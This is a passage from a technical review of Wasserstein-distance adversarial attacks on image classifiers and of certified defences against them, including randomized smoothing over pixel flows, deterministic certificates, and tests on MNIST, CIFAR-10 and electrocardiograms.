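| Rotation by 20° | 91.9% → 79.1% | 64.1% → 70.6% |
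| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 98.6% → 88.0% | 35.1% → 69.5% |
| Blur, 5 pixels wide | 93.1% → 75.1% | 17.8% → 35.1% |
| Blur, 7 pixels wide | 62.4% → 58.4% | 15.4% → 24.7% |

The defended classifier did better in five of the eighteen distortion tests: the three CIFAR-10 blurs, the largest CIFAR-10 rotation and, by one point, the longest MNIST translation. The paper presents only the blur results as a success.

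The defended classifiers lose less accuracy than the standard one when CIFAR-10 images are rotated, but their lower starting accuracy hides some of this benefit. A 10° rotation lowered the standard classifier's accuracy by 8.2 points and the defended one's by 3.1. At 20° the losses were 30.7 and 13.8 points, which left the defended classifier more accurate despite its lower starting point. Translation left little to improve on CIFAR-10, since the standard classifier lost only about a point even with the longest shift.

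This pattern does not hold on MNIST. A blur three pixels wide lowered accuracy by 0.3 points for the standard classifier and 4.8 points for the defended one, although the blur's average distance of 0.3 is well below the largest training budget. Adversarial training therefore does not necessarily help against a distortion, even when the threat model includes it. The CIFAR-10 gain is also not necessarily specific to Wasserstein training, because the paper does not report how classifiers trained on ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks performed on the same blurs.

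The blur results also support the suspicion that the attack on the defended CIFAR-10 classifier stalled at 43% accuracy. A blur five pixels wide has an average distance of 1.6, close to the largest budget in that test if the listed budgets count 1,024 pixels per image. It moves mass by at most two pixels in each direction, so even an attack restricted to a 5×5 neighbourhood could produce it. This fixed blur cut the classifier's accuracy to 35.1%, lower than the 43% reached by the attack. Some blurred images lie outside the ball, since 1.6 is an average, but an effective attack should still have reduced accuracy much further than a blur chosen without regard to the classifier.

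### Later attacks and benchmarks

Subramanyam, in *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, reports even lower accuracies with unbalanced transport, which penalises differences in mass instead of forbidding them:

| Classifier | MNIST: no attack → attack | CIFAR-10: no attack → attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.89% → 1.7% | 94.76% → 0.0% |
| 2019 defence | 97.28% → 0.0% | 81.68% → 0.67% |
| Defence from *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* | 92.77% → 4.66% | 84.38% → 0.0% |

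The attack also reduced accuracy on the Tiny ImageNet dataset from 61.6% to 3.35%. It took 3.2 minutes on the MNIST test set, compared with 43 minutes for the 2020 attack.

These results do not show that the defences fail within the usual Wasserstein ball. Subramanyam limits the cost of the transport plan to 0.2 but notes that this distance is not comparable with that of the earlier papers. An unbalanced plan need not account for all the mass in either image, so its cost can be small even when the image changes a lot. One rotated image in the paper has a distance of 0.0015 from its original, whereas rotating MNIST digits by 5° gives an average distance of 0.5 in the usual units.

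Other researchers have used the 2019 attack to test methods that were not trained on it. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) compares methods for recovering the original image from an attacked one, all trained on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. On ImageNet images attacked at ε = 0.1, the classifier gave the recovered image the same label as the original in 92.5% to 97.5% of cases, depending on the method. The paper describes this as a harder test than the pixelwise attacks. It does not test the sparser attacks of Wu and colleagues, which may leave different traces.

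Benchmarks that combine several attacks could show how newer defences perform, but the *MultiRobustBench* (2023) leaderboard does not include a Wasserstein attack. It covers ℓp changes, the smooth displacements of Xiao and colleagues, recolouring, elastic distortions and changes to JPEG compression. No later attack within the balanced ball appears to have lowered the accuracies that Wu and colleagues reported in 2020, so their figures remain the best available upper limits on the accuracy under attack of the classifiers they tested.

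## Proofs of robustness within the ball

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the classifier's answer for a given image, so it also holds against attacks not yet invented. The share of test images with a certificate for the correct class is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, while the accuracy measured against any particular attack is an upper limit. For the Wasserstein ball, the gap between these limits is still large.

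### Why a separate range for each pixel fails

Many certification methods track ranges of values through the network. They start with the lowest and highest value each pixel can take, compute the lowest and highest value of every weighted sum in the first layer, and continue layer by layer. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no allowed change can alter the prediction. This suits an ℓ∞ budget, under which all pixels can reach the ends of their ranges at once.

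An earth mover's budget can fail to narrow the range of values that each pixel can take. Take a 10×10 image of uniform mid-grey, in which each pixel holds 0.01 of the mass and a white pixel would hold 0.02. With a budget of 0.01, an attacker can move all of any one pixel's mass to a neighbouring pixel, which turns the first black and the second white. Each pixel's range therefore runs from 0 to 0.02, the full scale from black to white.

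Suppose a classifier's score is the mass in the left half of the image minus the mass in the right half. The original image scores 0. The ranges allow the score to fall to −1, because an image with a black left half and a white right half fits all 100 of them. That image is at a distance of 2.5 from the original, 250 times the budget. Within the budget, the attacker can move a mass of at most 0.01 across the middle, which lowers the score to −0.02.

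For a mid-grey image with n pixels, each pixel's range covers every possible value once the budget reaches 1/n, which is about 0.0013 for a 28×28 image and 0.00002 for a 224×224 one. MNIST images are mostly black, so the attacker has to move mass from the strokes. If the pixel values add up to 100, filling a black pixel that is k pixels from the nearest white one uses 0.01k of the budget, so a budget of 0.1 is enough to fill any one pixel within ten pixels of a stroke.

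Wong and colleagues identified this obstacle in 2019. They showed that one family of certificates requires the worst case of only a single weighted sum over the ball, which a simplified version of projected Sinkhorn can find. But those certificates also require a range for the input of every unit in the network, and these ranges are computed starting from the pixels. They left open whether efficient certificates are possible without these ranges.

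### Voting under random noise

Levine and Feizi avoided ranges by using randomised smoothing, which turns any base classifier into a new one that decides by vote. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the base classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. If two inputs are close, their noisy copies overlap so much that the votes must be similar.

The overlap is easy to calculate for Laplace noise, which has density e^(−|t|/b)/(2b) at t and standard deviation σ = √2·b. Shifting the input by s changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(|s|/b), because |t − s| and |t| differ by at most |s|. If every number in a list gets its own independent noise, these factors multiply, so the share of votes for any class differs by a factor of at most e^(√2ρ/σ) between two lists whose ℓ1 distance is ρ.

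Suppose the winning class gets a share p of the votes. After the change it still has at least p·e^(−√2ρ/σ), and any other class has at most (1 − p)·e^(√2ρ/σ). The winner stays ahead as long as

ρ ≤ (σ / 2√2) · ln(p / (1 − p)).

Lecuyer and colleagues developed this ℓ1 certificate before anyone applied it to transport. To use it, Levine and Feizi had to find a way to represent images as lists of numbers whose ℓ1 distance is the earth mover's distance.

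### Adding the noise to flows

In a single row of pixels, flows between neighbours do exactly this. Let dᵢ be the net mass that moves from pixel i to pixel i + 1 when x turns into x̃, so that x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + dᵢ₋₁ − dᵢ, with no flow past either end. Adding up the first i of these equations gives

dᵢ = (x₁ + … + xᵢ) − (x̃₁ + … + x̃ᵢ).

The solution is unique, and the sum of the |dᵢ| is the cumulative formula for the earth mover's distance. Every image can be described by the flows that produce it from a fixed reference image r. Flows add, so subtracting the flows for x from the flows for x̃ gives the flows from x to x̃, and the ℓ1 norm of that difference is W(x, x̃).

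For example, let r have all its mass on the first of four pixels, and take the earlier pair x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) and z = (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4):

| | Pixel 1 to 2 | Pixel 2 to 3 | Pixel 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flows from r to x | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Flows from r to z | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The differences add up to 1.0, the distance between x and z. The ℓ1 certificate applies to a classifier that takes flows as input, builds the image from them and classifies it. The program never needs r, because adding noise to the flows from r to x gives the same image as applying random flows to x directly.

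In two dimensions, mass can circulate around a block of pixels without changing the image, so many lists of flows describe the same picture. Two lists chosen at random may be much further apart than the images they describe. The proof survives for two reasons:

1. Whichever list describes x, the neighbouring-flow theorem guarantees that some list for x̃ is at an ℓ1 distance of exactly W(x, x̃) from it. The certificate protects the answer for that list.
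2. The noisy copies of x̃ depend only on x̃ and the noise, so every list for x̃ gets the same votes. The protected answer is therefore the classifier's answer for x̃.

So far, ρ measures city-block distance. A straight-line budget of ε fits inside a city-block budget of √2·ε, so the certified radius for the straight-line distance is

(σ / 4) · ln(p / (1 − p)).

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, this is 0.0025 × 4.595, or about 0.0115.

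### Why flow noise does less damage

A simpler alternative is to add Laplace noise to each pixel and rely on a Wasserstein ball of radius ε lying inside an ℓ1 ball of radius 2ε. For the same σ and p, the certified radius is smaller by a factor of √2. The measured difference is larger, because base classifiers are more accurate when the noise is added to flows.

Levine and Feizi explain this with the total brightness of a k×k patch, which could show whether part of a digit's stroke is there. With pixel noise, all k² pixels contribute, so the variance of the total is k²σ². With flow noise, flows between pixels inside the patch leave the total unchanged. Only the 4k flows across the patch's edge change it, so its variance is 4kσ².

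| Patch | Standard deviation with pixel noise | Standard deviation with flow noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 1σ | 2σ |
| 4×4 | 4σ | 4σ |
| 10×10 | 10σ | 6.3σ |

Flow noise is therefore worse for single pixels and better for patches more than four pixels wide. It should suit classifiers that rely more on broad shapes than on fine texture, which may be one reason the method works better on digits than on photographs.

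### Certified radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The true p is unknown, so Levine and Feizi use 1,000 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 10,000 to find a lower limit on p with 95% confidence. The median certified radius is the largest radius at which at least half of the test images have a certificate for the correct class.

| σ on MNIST | Flow noise: accuracy without attack | Flow noise: median radius | Pixel noise: accuracy without attack | Pixel noise: median radius |
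|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.71% | 0.0101 | 98.87% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 97.98% | 0.0132 | 97.44% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 93.99% | 0.0095 | 91.11% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.22% | 0 | 61.44% | 0 |

The largest median radius with flow noise, 0.0132, is about twice the largest with pixel noise. At σ = 0.01, the base classifier labelled 94.95% of single noisy images correctly with flow noise and 89.32% with pixel noise. More noise raises the radius for a given p but also makes the votes less decisive, so the median radius peaks at a moderate σ.

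The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit on p is still only 0.9997, which caps the radius at about 2.03σ. At σ = 0.005 the cap is 0.0101, exactly the reported median. At least half of the images therefore had unanimous votes, and more samples would have given larger radii.

These certified radii cover only small changes. In a digit whose pixel values add up to 100, a radius of 0.0132 covers moving the ink of 1.3 white pixels by one pixel. On CIFAR-10, the best median certified radius was 0.000223, with σ = 0.0002. That classifier had 77.57% accuracy without an attack, compared with 94.7% for an undefended one. An average colour value in a 32×32 image holds 0.000326 of the mass, so this radius doesn't cover moving one such value to the next pixel. The smallest budget in the CIFAR-10 attacks of Wu and colleagues, 0.001, is more than four times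 this radius.

### The gap between proof and attack

Levine and Feizi also ran the 2019 attack on their smoothed MNIST classifier. The median radius at which it succeeded was about a hundred times the median certified radius. The true median distance to the nearest adversarial example therefore lies between roughly 0.013 and 1.3.

The test was strict in that it checked the smoothed classifier with 10,000 fresh noisy copies at every step and counted a single wrong answer or abstention as a success for the attacker. But the attack was weak. On a standard MNIST classifier, it needed more than three times the average budget of the attack in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*. If that stronger attack reduced the smoothed classifier's measured robustness by the same factor, the gap would shrink to about thirtyfold. The later attack papers tested other defences, so nobody seems to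 have measured the gap with a stronger attack.

The same weakness affects the comparison with adversarial training. Under the 2019 attack, smoothing protected MNIST images better than adversarial training did at small budgets and worse at large ones. On CIFAR-10, smoothing did better than no defense but not better than adversarial training. Stronger attacks have since broken both adversarially trained classifiers, but the smoothing certificates remain valid.

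Some of the gap comes from the certificate, because the argument above bounds the winner's loss and a rival's gain separately, as if both could happen in full. Bounding the combined share of all the other classes is enough. After the change, that share is at most (1 − p)·e^(√2ρ/σ), and the winner is safe while this bound is no more than one half. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives the resulting ℓ1 radius, −b·ln(2(1 − p)), as part of a more general framework.

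The flow argument also works with this formula, which makes the straight-line radius −(σ/2)·ln(2(1 − p)). For σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.0196 instead of 0.0115. Applying the formula to the votes behind the published medians would raise those medians from 0.0132 to about 0.023 on MNIST and from 0.000223 to about 0.00038 on CIFAR-10, with no new experiments. This improvement is real but small compared with a hundredfold gap.

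### Certificates without noise

Wegel and colleagues use the same flows to certify an ordinary classifier, without noise or voting. Building an image from flows takes only addition and subtraction, so this step can be merged into the network's first layer. The equivalent network takes flows as input, and existing ℓ1 certificates apply to it.

This also deals with the problem of pixel ranges, at least in the first layer. The dual formula implies that a budget of ε can change a weighted sum by at most ε times the largest difference between neighbouring weights. In the 10×10 example, the weights are 1 on the left and −1 on the right, so the limit is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, which is the true maximum change.

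Wegel and colleagues tested a three-layer network on 100 MNIST images and certified radii about four times those of a smoothed classifier whose base classifier had similar accuracy, around 98%. Their radii use city-block distance, while the published smoothing radii use straight-line distance. If they compared the two directly, a factor of √2 comes from the different distance measures, and the real advantage is closer to threefold.

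They do not claim their guarantees are better in general. The program they used, FROWN, gets much worse as networks get deeper, because its bounds loosen with every layer. Smoothing treats the base classifier as a black box, so its guarantee does not depend on depth.

Their certificate can also be tightened by excluding flows that would leave pixels with negative mass. The ℓ1 ball contains many such flows on MNIST, where most pixels are black and have no mass to move. Excluding them made the certificate about 1.6 times larger in one example with a linear classifier. With these flows excluded, a verifier that could decide every case exactly would certify a radius equal to the distance to the nearest adversarial image. Such verifiers exist but are generally practical only for small networks, and Wegel and colleagues did not test one.

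### Heartbeat recordings

Time series are one-dimensional, so flows are unique. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) tests Wasserstein smoothing on electrocardiograms, using σ = 0.01 and 100 noisy copies per recording. Certified accuracy could reach 100% at radii below 0.01. It fell as the radius grew, then levelled off above 0.1.

The level stretch is probably an artefact. The study describes no confidence limit on p, and if the average rounds to 1, the formula gives an infinite radius. Even if all 100 copies agreed, a 95% confidence limit would support a radius of only about 0.012, so the results beyond that radius are not proofs.

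The study also applied smoothing, with σ = 0.1, to recordings that had already fooled the undefended classifiers. Smoothing restored some correct answers when the changes were small, but the gain was limited once the distance exceeded 0.06. When the attacker could also make larger changes to individual values, smoothing helped very little at any distance. An attack aimed at the smoothed classifier could only do more damage.

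### Later ℓ1 certificates

No stronger certificate for the Wasserstein ball around an image seems to have appeared between 2021 and 2026. Certificates for pixelwise ℓ1 changes have improved, and some could in principle replace the one Levine and Feizi used.

In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) draw a random threshold for each pixel to split the scale from 0 to 1 into two parts, then replace the pixel's value with the midpoint of the part it falls in. If the thresholds range from 0 to 2λ, two images give different results with probability at most their ℓ1 distance divided by 2λ. This holds even if all the pixels share one threshold. A program can therefore try every threshold that matters for ordinary image files and count the classifier's votes exactly, so the guarantee no longer depends on sampling.

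For flows in two dimensions, however, rounding a flow to a midpoint breaks the second step of the proof. Different lists of flows can describe the same image, but rounding them gives different images. The votes then depend on which list is chosen, and the certificate may apply to a list that the classifier never uses. Added noise avoids this problem, so improvements that keep the noise are easier to transfer to two-dimensional flows.

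*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) keeps Laplace noise but calculates its effect through a locally linearised model of the network. It reports certified accuracy of 84.3% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, compared with 60.4% for the best earlier Laplace method in its comparison. The guarantee depends on how well the linear approximation holds, and the reported results are for changes to pixels, not flows.

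Other work certifies different threat models. *Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023) guarantees a classifier's accuracy when a whole dataset shifts, but does not cover moving mass within one image. *TSS* (2020) certifies named transformations by adding noise to the parameter that controls them, such as the strength of a blur. With Laplace noise on a single parameter, the radius is again −b·ln(2(1 − p)) if all the other votes could go to one rival class, but it measures change in the parameter instead of transported mass. This approach is more promising for translations, since moving a digit by one pixel gives an earth mover's distance about 76 times the best median radius certified for that distance on MNIST.
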